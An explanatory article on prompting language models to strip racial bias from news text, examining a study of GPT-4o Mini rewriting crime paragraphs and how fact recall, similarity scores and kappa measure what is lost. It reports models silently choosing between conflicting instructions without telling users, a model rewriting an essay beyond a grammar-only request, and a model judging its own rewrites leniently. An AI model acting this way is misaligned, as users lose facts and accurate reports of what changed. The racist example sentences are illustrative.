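# Asking a language model to remove racial bias from a text: what gets neutralised and which facts are lost

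## What a request to remove racial bias asks a model to change

A debiasing prompt asks a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to rewrite a text without bias. The user pastes in a paragraph with a line or a page of instructions, and the model returns a new version without being retrained. When the paragraph concerns a racial group, the user usually wants the model to remove stereotypes and loaded wording but keep the facts.

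Early prompts of this kind were one line long. Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, gave two small models phrases from abusive Reddit comments with instructions such as "rephrase the previous text to remove bias". Later prompts can fill a page. Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing the Narrative*, wrote three such prompts for American crime news, listing what the model must keep as well as what it must remove.

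Whatever the length of the prompt, the model generates a complete new text from the original and the instruction, and it can keep, alter or drop any part of the original. Redaction software instead replaces chosen items, such as names, with placeholders and leaves every other word as it was. Because a rewrite has no placeholders to mark the changes, a reader has to check all of it.

Models can make changes that nobody asked for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. In one condition, the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Given the grammar instruction, Anthropic's Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition that the student never wrote, that America is not ready until it can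 introduce the cars efficiently. The prompt also contained an expert's feedback on the essay, which probably led to some of the larger changes.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that style changes too. Three models revised 300 personal narratives under a general request to improve them, and each of the 13 style markers moved in the same direction in all three. The new versions had fewer contractions, less first person and more elaborate punctuation. Neither study concerns race or bias, but both suggest that some of what changes under a debiasing prompt would have changed under any request to revise, which is one source of over-editing, meaning changes to wording that was not biased.

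### Four things that one sentence may contain

Take an invented sentence from a hostile news report:

> In a shameful farce, a Black nurse, oversensitive as they all are, won £14,000 on Monday after a tribunal ruled that the hospital had passed her over for promotion because of her race.

"Oversensitive as they all are" is a stereotype, a trait attributed to people because of the group they belong to. "In a shameful farce" is emotional language, wording that goes beyond the facts to provoke contempt. "Black" is a racial descriptor. The tribunal's finding that the hospital acted "because of her race" is a fact about race that anyone can check against the ruling.

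A good rewrite removes the references to farce and oversensitivity and leaves the rest alone. A bad one might also remove the fact that a hospital had discriminated, leaving an inoffensive sentence such as "A nurse received compensation on Monday after a tribunal ruling on a dispute over a promotion."

*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) cites work from 2018 in which abuse-detection programs were more likely to flag a text as offensive if it contained identity words such as "black". Those programs only classified texts, but a rewriting model that also treated the mention of race as bias would delete the racial descriptor and could easily leave the contemptuous wording.

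A racial descriptor can also reflect either the race a person identifies with or the race others perceive, a distinction Field and colleagues make. Police descriptions normally report the perceived race. RTDNA, the broadcast journalists' association, warns in its *Guidelines for Racial Identification* that early details from officers at a scene may be a best guess, and advises reporters to withhold a person's race if neither the person nor the family can confirm it. A rewrite that changes "a man whom a witness described as Hispanic" to "a Hispanic man" therefore alters a fact, even though every word in it is neutral.

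The hardest distinction to draw is between a stereotype and an unwelcome fact. Bauer and colleagues needed a rule for it because they paid people to write the unbiased versions used to score their models. One group of workers rewrote the biased phrases, another checked the results, and a third repaired the ones that failed. They told the workers that bias may appear in single words such as slurs, in the sentiment of a phrase, or in subtler phrasing. Under their rule, stating a fact is not biased, but attributing an intent to everyone in a group is. A rewrite would therefore keep "The census counted 4,000 Muslims in the town" but remove the claim about intent from "The town's 4,000 Muslims are waiting to impose their law on the rest."

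The rule is useful because it stops a rewriter from deleting a number merely because someone misused it. But a rewriter can't tell from the text alone whether a statistic is true, so Bauer and colleagues told their workers to look facts up on the web when they lacked context. The rule also misses bias in the choice of which facts to report. A newspaper that prints the ethnicity of every immigrant thief and of no other thief states only facts and attributes no intent to anyone, and rewriting a single paragraph cannot supply the stories the newspaper left out.

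### When race belongs in the text

Whether to keep an accurate racial or ethnic descriptor depends on the story. "Police arrested a 24-year-old Vietnamese man on suspicion of stealing two jackets from a shop on Mill Street" loses nothing important without the word "Vietnamese". But if a model shortens "A man shouted an anti-Asian slur at a Vietnamese shopkeeper and hit him, and prosecutors charged him with a hate crime" to "A man made offensive remarks to a shopkeeper and hit him", it keeps the assault but removes the basis for the hate crime charge.

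Newsrooms have faced this choice for decades, and many American ones follow the Stylebook of the news agency Associated Press (AP). The journalism magazine CJR's *AP updates guidance on mentions of race, accent marks, and more* (2019) quotes the rule AP adopted that year, which is to leave out a person's race or ethnicity unless it is "clearly relevant" and the story shows the reader why. Associated Press' later *Why we will lowercase white* quotes more of the guidance, which says that race is often irrelevant and that needless attention to it can come across as bigotry. The guidance also warns that omissions "can render people invisible", so AP does not treat leaving race out as automatically safe.

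The current Stylebook is the 58th edition. Masthead's *New Associated Press Stylebook released* (2026) says it updates the entries on race-related coverage, and ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026) mentions a new separate entry for Native Americans and Indigenous peoples. The test for naming someone's race appears to be the same in substance. In September 2026, PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for Back-to-School, Football, Midterm Elections and More* (2026) still described the test as whether race is necessary for the story or irrelevant.

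Kutztown University's *KU Style Guide* lists occasions on which race is pertinent, and WashU credits AP for such a list in its own guide. They include historic firsts, such as the first Black president, and conflicts that involve race. Race is also pertinent in the search for a suspect or a missing person, provided the description is detailed and not solely racial. Once the police have found the person, the racial reference should be removed. A model that receives one paragraph without a date or a follow-up therefore can't tell whether the reference still belongs.

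The relevance of race can be hard to judge even with the whole story at hand. Poynter (2002), the journalism institute, reminded editors that a dispute between people of different races is not necessarily about race. Newsroom policies also differ, and some newsrooms treat a racial identifier as just as much a fact as a person's name, according to the Online News Association's *Racial, ethnic, religious, gender and sexual orientation references*. A prompt containing only "remove racial bias" leaves the choice of policy to the model, and the user may not learn which one it applied.

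AP is firmer about racism itself. In 2019, it told journalists not to write "racially charged" or "racially tinged" where "racist" truly applies, and said they need not examine a speaker's motives before calling a statement racist, according to The Journalist's Resource. *Writing about culture, ethnicity and race*, from the physics magazine Symmetry, quotes AP's explanation that such phrases are "euphemisms which convey little meaning". AP prefers writers to describe particular words or acts, rather than people, as racist.

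This guidance conflicts with a debiasing prompt. "Racially charged remarks" has the neutral tone the prompt calls for, but it hides what the man said. Kutztown University tells its writers to give specifics and to print a derogatory term only in rare cases where the story depends on it. "He used a racist slur for Black people" is specific without printing the slur. It also keeps the author's bias separate from quoted bias, meaning biased wording that belongs to a person or document under discussion. A model that takes a slur out of the author's own voice removes bias, but if it also removes all trace that a defendant used one, the text loses evidence.

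### Measuring what survives

Checking whether a rewrite kept the facts means comparing it with the original. Researchers do this in several ways, and a rewrite can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Counting shared words is the crudest way to score a rewrite. Bauer and colleagues scored each model's output out of 100 by its word overlap with a human-written version. The original biased phrases, left unedited, scored 49.9, while neither model averaged much above 31 under any set of instructions.

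Cosine similarity avoids the dependence on identical words. An embedding model, which is a separate program, turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and the lists are then treated as arrows in space. For lists a and b the score is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, so that only their directions affect the score. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite directions.

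The weakness arises because everything a text means has to be compressed into a single direction, as *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) points out. A long sentence that loses one decisive word keeps its topic and nearly all of its vocabulary, so its direction may hardly change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of a sentence about research grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well", scored 0.96. When one of them was negated, the pair scored 0.98.

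*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows that embeddings register negation, but that extensive rewording can affect them more. In a plain comparison, reversing a statement moved the embedding less than faithfully restating it in all 180 cases. But people reverse a statement by inserting a word, and they restate it by replacing most of the words. When the comparison controlled for this, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. A thorough debiasing rewrite that keeps every fact may well score lower on similarity to the original than a near-copy of the nurse's story without "because of her race".

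*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) builds test sentences by making small edits, such as negating a verb, swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, dropping a detail, or using a vaguer word ("animal" for "snake"). Dropped details and vaguer words seem the most likely damage from a request for neutral language, as when "slur" becomes "remark" or "the officer hit him" becomes "he suffered an injury". But Li and colleagues kept only sentences that flatly contradicted the original, and two thirds of their final set are negations and opposites, so an embedding model could do well on the test and still miss dropped details and vaguer words.

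Human similarity ratings come from readers who understand the text. Kuo and colleagues asked five people to rate the similarity of the original and rewritten paragraphs from −2 to 2. The average captures a general impression of meaning but does not record which fact is missing. A reader who thinks the gist is intact may give a high rating to a paragraph that no longer names the perpetrator. With an expert checklist, someone who knows the field answers fixed questions about each rewrite, as news editors have done for missing facts in news sentences. This takes longer but gives a far more usable answer.

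Fact recall is the fraction of the original's facts that a rewrite keeps. The sentence about the nurse contains seven facts: the winner is a nurse, she is Black, she won £14,000, it happened on Monday, a tribunal ruled, the hospital had passed her over for promotion, and it did so because of her race. The bland rewrite keeps the nurse, the Monday and the ruling, but makes the sum and the hospital's conduct too vague to count, so its recall is 3/7, or 0.43. A rewrite that cut only "because of her race" would have a recall of 6/7, or 0.86, despite losing the point of the story.

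Whoever counts the facts has to decide which matter most and whether "Vietnamese" in the shoplifting story should be on the list. If it is, a rewrite that follows AP's advice scores lower for leaving it out. Recall also doesn't measure additions, such as the condition that Claude Haiku wrote into the student's essay.

This counting is slow, so researchers often use a language model as a judge to score a language model's output. Kuo and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini rewrite the paragraphs and then score its own rewrites for remaining bias, with human raters as a check. The judge also needs testing, usually by planting an error. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) describes giving a judge documents with one sentence negated, an "and" swapped for an "or", or a name or date replaced, and asking it for a similarity score.

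*Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tests whether a judge approves a planted edit more often when the surrounding sentences have been smoothed to fit it. The edit changes "roughly" to "exactly" in a research text. The judge receives one version with only that word changed and another with the surrounding sentences smoothed as well, and it should reject both. A debiased paragraph is smooth throughout, so a change in meaning hidden by smoothing seems the more relevant danger.

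Studies report how far judges agree, whether the judges are people or models. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. Two models can have the same raw agreement but different kappas. In Kuo and colleagues' test of bias detection, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 8B each matched the human majority 92.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.72 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B.

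## Crime news: what three debiasing prompts tell the model to remove

Kuo and colleagues' study of American crime news comes closest to a direct test of debiasing prompts on text about race. The team, at New York University Abu Dhabi, collected more than 30,000 articles published between 2013 and 2023 by five outlets, including Fox News, CNN and the Daily Beast. Language models checked each paragraph for racial bias, and GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then rewrote biased paragraphs using each of three prompts.

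The paper's appendix includes the full prompts. Prompt 1 gives general instructions about facts and bias. Prompt 2 repeats them and adds rules for quotations. Prompt 3 has stricter rules for quotations and limits what the model may write about race, motives and controversial events.

### The instructions that all three prompts share

Each prompt begins by telling the model to analyse a paragraph "that contains racial bias". This was usually true in the study, because the detection step came first. If the prompt is used on an unbiased paragraph, the statement is false, and no instruction allows the model to return the text unchanged.

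The prompts then tell the model to keep "core events and actions", "relevant context and details", and "verified facts and statistics". The qualifiers leave room for the model to drop facts. It has to decide which context is relevant, and since it can't verify a statistic from the paragraph alone, it could drop a crime figure and arguably still follow the instruction. Further down, though, each prompt requires the rewrite to maintain, without qualification, "all factual information from the original".

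The rewrite must also remove "identified racial biases". The detection step produced a list of biased sentences, but the printed prompts do not include that list, so the model may have had to find the bias again.

Another clause calls for neutral descriptors "that avoid racial connotations". A neutral descriptor is a word such as "man" or "resident" that identifies someone without judging them. The clause works well on "thug", which becomes "man", but is less clear for "Black man". Taken literally, it allows "Black", which states a race rather than hinting at one. A cautious model could still easily shorten the phrase to "man".

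Some words express a judgement and also convey information. In *BiasBlocker*, Nguyen, Baris-Schlicht and colleagues asked ChatGPT to debias a sentence about an "illegal alien" charged with rape. ChatGPT wrote "a person" instead, which removed the insult but also the claim about immigration status.

The clause on emotional language covers only language "that reinforces racial stereotypes". This limit is sensible because it lets a mother's grief at a funeral, which reinforces no stereotype, stay in the text. The clause is harder to apply to "savage", which feeds an old stereotype when the suspect is Black but may feed none when he is white. The model therefore has to consider whom each word describes and can't rely on a list of banned words.

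The prompts also ask for the original meaning and intent "where appropriate", presumably because some authors intend to make readers afraid of a group.

The model returns its answer in labelled fields that a program can read. They include the new paragraph, a summary of the changes in fewer than five words, and an explanation of how the model preserved the facts. The summary has room for a phrase such as "Removed racial stereotypes" but not for a list of what was removed. There is no field for facts lost in the rewrite, and a model that must explain how it preserved the facts is unlikely to report that it lost any.

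### Rules for quotations in Prompt 2

Prompt 1 does not mention quotations, so the model has to determine whether a defendant's slur counts as bias in the article. Prompt 2 tells the model to remove quoted bias. Under this prompt, the model should report a biased quotation indirectly, with a phrase such as "The witness described the suspects". It may quote the unbiased parts of a statement and paraphrase the rest. If a person in the story shared an article with an inflammatory title, the rewrite should describe the article's topic, as in "He shared an article with anti-Muslim content".

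These rules remove the exact words, but they can preserve what kind of words they were. The reader can still tell from "anti-Muslim content" whom the article attacked.

Selective quotation can distort a statement more than paraphrase. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a reporter that a suspect was "polite, for one of them". A rewrite that quotes only the unbiased word, "polite", makes the shopkeeper's insult read as a compliment.

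Paraphrasing a quotation risks losing the source of the claim. If a witness guessed that two suspects were Somali gang members, "A witness described the suspects as gang members" still attributes the guess to the witness. "The suspects were gang members" makes it the newspaper's own claim, in a tone that would not look biased. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls this kind of loss factwashing and gives the example of an AI system that stores the remark "someone said Alice was promoted" as a plain record of her promotion.

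Kwon built software that compares a rewrite with its source and flags such losses, partly by using a list of words that signal attribution. On political news articles in which experts had marked every attribution, the list found only 49% of them, because English has no fixed set of ways to report what someone said. On a sample of 200 sentences, a language model asked whether each sentence contained an attribution found 60%, compared with 45% for the list. An automatic check on paraphrased quotations would therefore miss many of the attributions it needs to compare.

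### What Prompt 3 adds

Prompt 3 reuses the example of the shared article, but the recommended wording is now "He shared an article containing inflammatory content", so the reader no longer learns that the article was about Muslims. Similarly, in an example about speech, the prompt tells the model to write "The individual made inappropriate comments" instead of saying that the individual used racial slurs toward a particular group. It also tells the model to avoid charged terms "even when describing it", which seems to rule out a compromise such as "he used a slur for Black people".

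For the rest of the paragraph, a separate set of rules tells the model to avoid "both explicit and implicit references to race, ethnicity, or religion" when it describes negative actions. For a routine shoplifting report, the result is roughly what the Associated Press would advise. But the rule has no exception for stories in which race is relevant, and it applies to victims as well as suspects. "A man set fire to a mosque" describes a negative action and refers to a religion, so the model would have to replace "mosque" with a word like "building".

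The model must also write about actions rather than motivations "when those motivations involve bias". This rule is the hardest to reconcile with crime reporting, because a biased motive distinguishes a hate crime from other crimes. Under it, a newspaper could report that a man killed for money or out of jealousy, but not that he killed out of racial hatred.

Finally, the model must use abstract wording for "highly charged incidents, movements, or figures" with strong racial connotations. The articles in the study cover the decade of the Ferguson protests and the murder of George Floyd. A sentence about Floyd's murder might become one about "an incident in Minneapolis", leaving out the victim and the crime.

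Prompt 3 nevertheless ends with the same instruction as the others, to maintain all factual information in the rewrite. The model cannot do that and also follow the prompt's own examples. Witnesses can confirm or dispute the fact that a man used racial slurs against a group, but the replacement, "inappropriate comments", could equally describe a sexual remark or a joke about someone's weight.

### One paragraph under the three prompts

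An invented paragraph shows how much information a text can lose under these rules. The versions below illustrate what each prompt permits and are not output from GPT-4o Mini.

> On another shameful Friday night in a city whose Black residents treat violence as a way of life, a 41-year-old white man punched a Black bus driver outside Carver Street station and broke his jaw. Two passengers told police that the man shouted "Go back to Africa". That morning he had shared an article headlined "Black Drivers Are Wrecking Our Buses". Prosecutors charged him with a hate crime and said he had picked the driver because the driver was Black. A Black Lives Matter march had passed the station an hour earlier.

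The author's own bias appears only in the opening words, which call the night shameful and attribute violence to the city's Black residents. Under Prompt 1, the model can cut those words, begin with "On Friday night, a white man of 41", and leave the rest unchanged.

Prompt 2 also requires changes to the quotation and the headline:

> On Friday night, a 41-year-old white man punched a Black bus driver outside Carver Street station and broke his jaw. Two passengers told police the man had shouted racist abuse. That morning he had shared an article with anti-Black content. Prosecutors charged him with a hate crime and said he had picked the driver for being Black. A Black Lives Matter march had passed the station an hour before the attack.

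A literal application of Prompt 3 gives this:

> On Friday night, a 41-year-old man punched a bus driver outside Carver Street station and broke his jaw. Two passengers told police that the man had made inappropriate comments. That morning he had shared an article containing inflammatory content. Prosecutors charged him over the attack. A march had passed the station an hour earlier.

The original contains 14 facts, counting the exact words of the shout and of the headline as one fact each. A fact that becomes vaguer counts as lost.

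| Fact in the original | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker was a man of 41 | kept | kept | kept |
| He was white | kept | kept | lost |
| The victim was a bus driver | kept | kept | kept |
| The victim was Black | kept | kept | lost |
| A punch broke the victim's jaw | kept | kept | kept |
| It happened outside Carver Street station on Friday night | kept | kept | kept |
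| Two passengers told police about the attacker's words | kept | kept | kept |
| The words were racist | kept | kept | lost |
| The words were "Go back to Africa" | kept | lost | lost |
| He had shared an anti-Black article that morning | kept | kept | lost |
| The headline was "Black Drivers Are Wrecking Our Buses" | kept | lost | lost |
| Prosecutors charged him with a hate crime | kept | kept | lost |
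| They said he picked the driver because he was Black | kept | kept | lost |
| A Black Lives Matter march had passed an hour earlier | kept | kept | lost |
| **Fact recall** | **14/14 = 1.00** | **12/14 = 0.86** | **5/14 = 0.36** |

Prompt 3 removes all nine facts that concern race and keeps the other five, so the remaining text could be a report of a quarrel over a fare.

Some entries depend on interpretation. Under Prompt 3, a model might read "hate crime" as the name of a charge rather than a statement of motive and keep it, which would raise recall to 6/14 (0.43). Under Prompt 1, a model might treat "white" and "Black" as words with racial connotations and cut them from the opening sentence. The prosecutors' statement would still give the victim's race, so recall would fall only to 13/14 (0.93).

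The 1.00 for Prompt 1 is also an upper limit that a real model may not reach. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) measured fact recall when open models of modest size rewrote patients' accounts of their illnesses as clinical summaries. The prompt told the models what to keep, including every symptom and number, and what to drop, such as emotion, metaphor and money worries. Recall was 0.96 for accounts already in a clinical style, 0.84 for those that dwelt on work and money, and 0.81 for those that dwelt on family and tradition.

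A language model counted those facts and no clinician checked its count, so the exact values are uncertain. But the models lost up to a fifth of the facts even with a prompt that told them in detail which ones to keep. They seem to have lost more when the facts were mixed in with material they had to remove, as they are in a biased news paragraph.

### How a model resolves the conflict

No version of the Carver Street paragraph can keep every fact and also obey Prompt 3's rules on race, so the model has to drop a fact or break a rule, and it will probably not tell the user. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with a built-in contradiction, such as an email that had to be exactly five sentences long and also contain at least ten. When a task had one contradiction, GPT-4o Mini answered without mentioning it 98% of the time.

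The model could often detect a contradiction in a set of instructions when that was its only task. It scored 83.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while guessing would score about 49. He and colleagues then added an instruction to look for conflicts and ask the user about them. GPT-4o Mini did so for 96% of the contradictory tasks, but also asked for clarification on 53% of the tasks without a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer without this added instruction, raised the problem in 45% of cases where a task had one or two contradictions.

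He and colleagues used only clear contradictions, and their annotators revised any that were open to interpretation. The conflict in Prompt 3 is less clear, because a model can leave out the slur as a detail that is not "relevant" and appear to obey every rule. A warning is therefore probably even less likely.

In the same experiments, models tended to follow the later of two conflicting rules. This doesn't help predict the outcome under Prompt 3, because the instruction to keep the facts appears both before and after the rules on race. The examples may matter more, since Prompt 3 includes "The individual made inappropriate comments" as a sentence to imitate but no rewrite that keeps an uncomfortable fact.

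In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found much the same. They gave five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o Mini, two opposing roles of equal rank, such as a conservative and a progressive. When asked whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of answers. In ordinary tasks, they never mentioned a conflict in half of their answers, and in 45% they followed one role and dropped the other.

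Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35% still leaned to one side. A debiased paragraph can also look like a compromise. The Prompt 3 account of the assault includes the date, place, injury and witnesses, so a reader who hasn't seen the original would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

A prompt can avoid some of this by stating which rule takes priority. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) contains a debiasing prompt for sentences from Dutch policy documents that requires the model to preserve all concrete facts "unless the factual wording itself is the biased framing" and to make the smallest edits that neutralise the bias. This makes keeping a fact the default, although the exception still requires judgement, and a model could misuse it to delete a reported slur. Kuo and colleagues' prompts don't set an order of priority or limit the size of the edits.

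### Whether a quoted slur counts as bias

The prompts give no reason for treating biased quotations as bias, but one possible use of the method would provide one. Kuo and colleagues suggest that browser extensions could give people "particularly sensitive to biased language" some control over what they read. Whether the reporter or a defendant used a slur may matter little to someone who sees slurs against their own group in the news every day.

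The argument for applying debiasing prompts to quotations doesn't depend only on sensitive readers. A reporter who wants to spread a stereotype can find a witness who believes it and quote him at length. A prompt that exempted everything inside quotation marks would miss this.

In the detection step, the prompt sets the highest bias score for content that "uses derogatory language" and makes no exception for language that the article only reports. An accurate court report that quotes a defendant's slurs could therefore count as extremely biased, and so could any rewrite that kept them.

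The main objection is that using a word is different from reporting that someone else used it, which philosophers call the use-mention distinction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to online moderation, where people often quote hateful statements in order to answer them. A system that doesn't make the distinction removes these answers along with the hateful statements. In crime news, the quoted words it removes may be the main evidence that an attack was racist.

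A British case shows that the choice can be difficult even for experienced editors. In July 2020, a car hit a young Black hospital worker in Bristol, and the men in it shouted racist abuse at him. According to Ofcom's *Points West BBC News* (2021), the BBC's lunchtime regional news reported the racial abuse and said police were treating the attack as a potential hate crime. In the evening edition, a white reporter also said the n-word in full, after a warning to viewers. The BBC broadcast that version three times.

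More than 18,000 people complained to the BBC. It first defended reporting the word in full, saying that the victim's family had asked it to do so and that senior editors had independently considered whether the context justified it. Within days the Director-General, Lord Hall, apologised and accepted that the BBC should have taken a different approach.

Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, accepted much of the case for quoting the word. It found that the word showed that the attack was racist and why the police suspected a hate crime. It still concluded that the context did not justify broadcasting the word in full, but took no further action because the BBC had already apologised and tightened its rules.

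Many complainants wanted the reporter to say "n-word" instead. That would have spared viewers the slur but still told them the abuse was racial, much as Prompt 2 allows "racist abuse" to replace a quotation. Under Prompt 3, even the lunchtime report would have needed changes, because it stated that the abuse was racial.

How strong the objection is therefore depends on how much the rewrite removes and who uses it. A reader who installs a filter has chosen it and can presumably still open the original article, but if a newspaper published the rewritten paragraph, its readers would have no original to compare it with. Kuo and colleagues also propose tools for journalists, although these would give feedback on biased wording during writing rather than replace the text.

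After a jury convicted the attackers, the victim's mother wrote in Avon and Somerset Police's *Family statement after men sentenced for attack on NHS worker* (2024) that they had shouted "the worst racist abuse" at her son. She did not repeat any of it. Prompt 2 gives a model no reason to change her sentence, but Prompt 3 would have it replace "the worst racist abuse" with "inappropriate comments".

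## Crime news: how much bias went and how much meaning stayed

Kuo and colleagues tried their three prompts on paragraphs that GPT-4o Mini had flagged as racially biased. To find these, they split more than 30,000 crime articles into 552,883 paragraphs and had the model score each from 0 to 2. A score of 0 means little or no bias. A score of 1 means moderate bias, which covers subtle stereotypes, generalisations about a racial group and "imbalanced representation". A score of 2 means extreme bias, which covers explicit prejudice and derogatory language.

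The model flagged only a small share of the text each year, from 1.5% in 2013 to 3.4% in 2015. Kuo and colleagues label these figures as shares of articles, but they also count 4,666 articles with biased language, roughly 15% of the collection. The yearly figures are therefore probably shares of paragraphs.

### Why 92.5% agreement needs a second number

Kuo and colleagues compared six models with human raters and chose GPT-4o Mini, which they also used for the rewriting. It matched the human majority 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa is more informative here because nearly all crime paragraphs are unbiased, and a model can agree with people on those without being good at finding bias.

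Suppose that 25 of 1,000 paragraphs are biased. A program that never flags anything is right about the other 975, so it agrees with people 97.5% of the time and finds nothing. A second program finds 20 of the 25 but wrongly flags 20 others. It also makes 25 mistakes, so its agreement is 97.5% too. Kappa separates the two:

κ = (Pa − Pc) / (1 − Pc)

Pa is the observed agreement, and Pc is the agreement expected by chance, given how often people and the program each flag a paragraph. For the program that flags nothing, Pa and Pc are both 0.975, so kappa is 0. The second program flags 40 paragraphs, so Pc is 0.025 × 0.04 + 0.975 × 0.96, or 0.937, and kappa is 0.60.

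Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item of a hospital checklist, but kappa was only 0.027.

The kappa formula can also be used to calculate chance agreement from raw agreement and kappa. Llama 3.1 8B had the same raw agreement as GPT-4o Mini but a kappa of 0.66. If each judgement was yes or no, chance agreement was about 78% for Llama and 73% for GPT-4o Mini. Llama's higher chance agreement implies that it flagged fewer paragraphs, so more of its agreement came from the easy, unbiased ones.

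A chance agreement of 73% also suggests that about 16% of the test paragraphs were biased, assuming that people and GPT-4o Mini flagged equally often. That is several times the share the model flagged in the whole collection, so the 92.5% doesn't apply there. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the collection's unbiased paragraphs, about 5,400 flags would be false, probably more than a third of the total.

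### Which outlets the model flagged

The Daily Beast had the highest average over the eleven years, at 5.1%, followed by Newsweek at 4.2%. The Washington Times averaged 2.7%, CNN 1.9% and Fox News 1.6%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the left-leaning Daily Beast published racially biased crime writing at about three times the rate of the conservative Fox News.

Another explanation, though only a hypothesis, is that the model flagged outlets for quoting the racism they reported. The detection prompt makes no exception for quoted slurs, and models of that period often confused quoting hatred with expressing it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, GPT-4 mistook 20% of replies to hate speech for hate speech in the writer's own voice. It was more than three times as likely to classify a reply to hate speech or misinformation as harmful when it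 made this kind of mistake.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 did much worse on sentences that condemn a hateful remark by repeating it, such as one calling people bigots if they say they hate gay people. It misclassified 93.75% of them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) also found that models misclassified tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate.

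The timing of the flags fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. In Missouri, the flagged share rose from 1.6% in 2013 to 7.7% in 2014, the year of the Ferguson protests. Kuo and colleagues interpret such peaks as a sign of more biased reporting during unrest. But reporters also quote racist remarks and accusations of racism more often when a story is about race.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. The detection prompt directs the model to "the writing styles or the narrative", which should focus it on the reporter's own words. CNN covered the same protests and had a low rate, so the Daily Beast may use more loaded language than CNN. Prompt 3 makes the model record whether each paragraph contains quotations or cited material, so comparing those answers by outlet would be an easy first test. A better test would be to delete the quotations from the flagged paragraphs and score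 what remains.

Besides quotations, factual reporting can cause false alarms. The language model in *Decoding News Bias* (2025) flagged factual reports of religious events as religiously biased. Names and dialect can also change a model's ratings. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. Most of the models also rated the same sentence as more toxic in African American Vernacular English than in standard American English. A detector with this tendency might flag a paragraph because of how a witness speaks.

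### How much bias remained

People and GPT-4o Mini both scored the rewritten paragraphs. The table gives the percentage in which they found no remaining bias.

| Prompt | Moderate bias, people | Moderate bias, GPT-4o Mini | Extreme bias, people | Extreme bias, GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 55.2 | 84.4 | 32.1 | 74.4 |
| Prompt 2 | 55.4 | 84.8 | 44.2 | 72.0 |
| Prompt 3 | 56.4 | 90.0 | 44.8 | 86.4 |

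All three prompts significantly reduced the average level of bias, whether people or the model did the scoring. But even with the best prompt, people saw bias in more than half of the paragraphs that had started out extreme. This is a strict test, since a paragraph that improves from extreme to moderate counts as a failure.

For moderate bias, people's figure was almost the same whichever prompt was used. For extreme bias, it rose by 12 points from Prompt 1 to Prompt 2, which mainly adds rules for quotations. This suggests that many of the extreme paragraphs contained quoted bias, as the hypothesis about the outlets would predict. But GPT-4o Mini's own scores show no such rise.

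Prompt 3 adds the rules against mentioning race, religion and biased motives. With extreme bias, these rules improved the score by 0.6 points when people rated the text and by 14.4 points when the model did. If the rules remove nearly as many facts as they did from the Carver Street paragraph, the improvement is not nearly worth the loss. The model's ratings may depend on racial vocabulary, which Prompt 3 removes, while people still notice what the paragraph implies.

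GPT-4o Mini's figures are higher than people's by 28 to 42 points for extreme bias and 29 to 34 points for moderate bias. The most likely reason is that the same model found the bias, rewrote the paragraph and judged the result. If it doesn't detect a stereotype, it will leave it in the rewrite and miss it again when judging. If it misses the bias in a paragraph at the detection step, that paragraph never enters the experiment.

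Models may also favour their own writing. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated its own feedback higher than human raters did, and rated feedback from teaching assistants lower.

People's scores are also an imperfect standard. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people tended to see more bias than a model judge did in answers the judge had scored low, apparently in part because they had read only summaries. Some raters may rarely call any text about race and crime completely unbiased. Having raters also score paragraphs that never contained bias would show how often they call those unbiased, which could make the 55% figure look better or worse.

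Raters also disagree with each other. Across four labelling tasks, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models agreed least with people on the texts people disagreed about most. People probably disagree a lot about a paragraph with most of its bias removed, so part of the gap may reflect real disagreement about what counts as bias.

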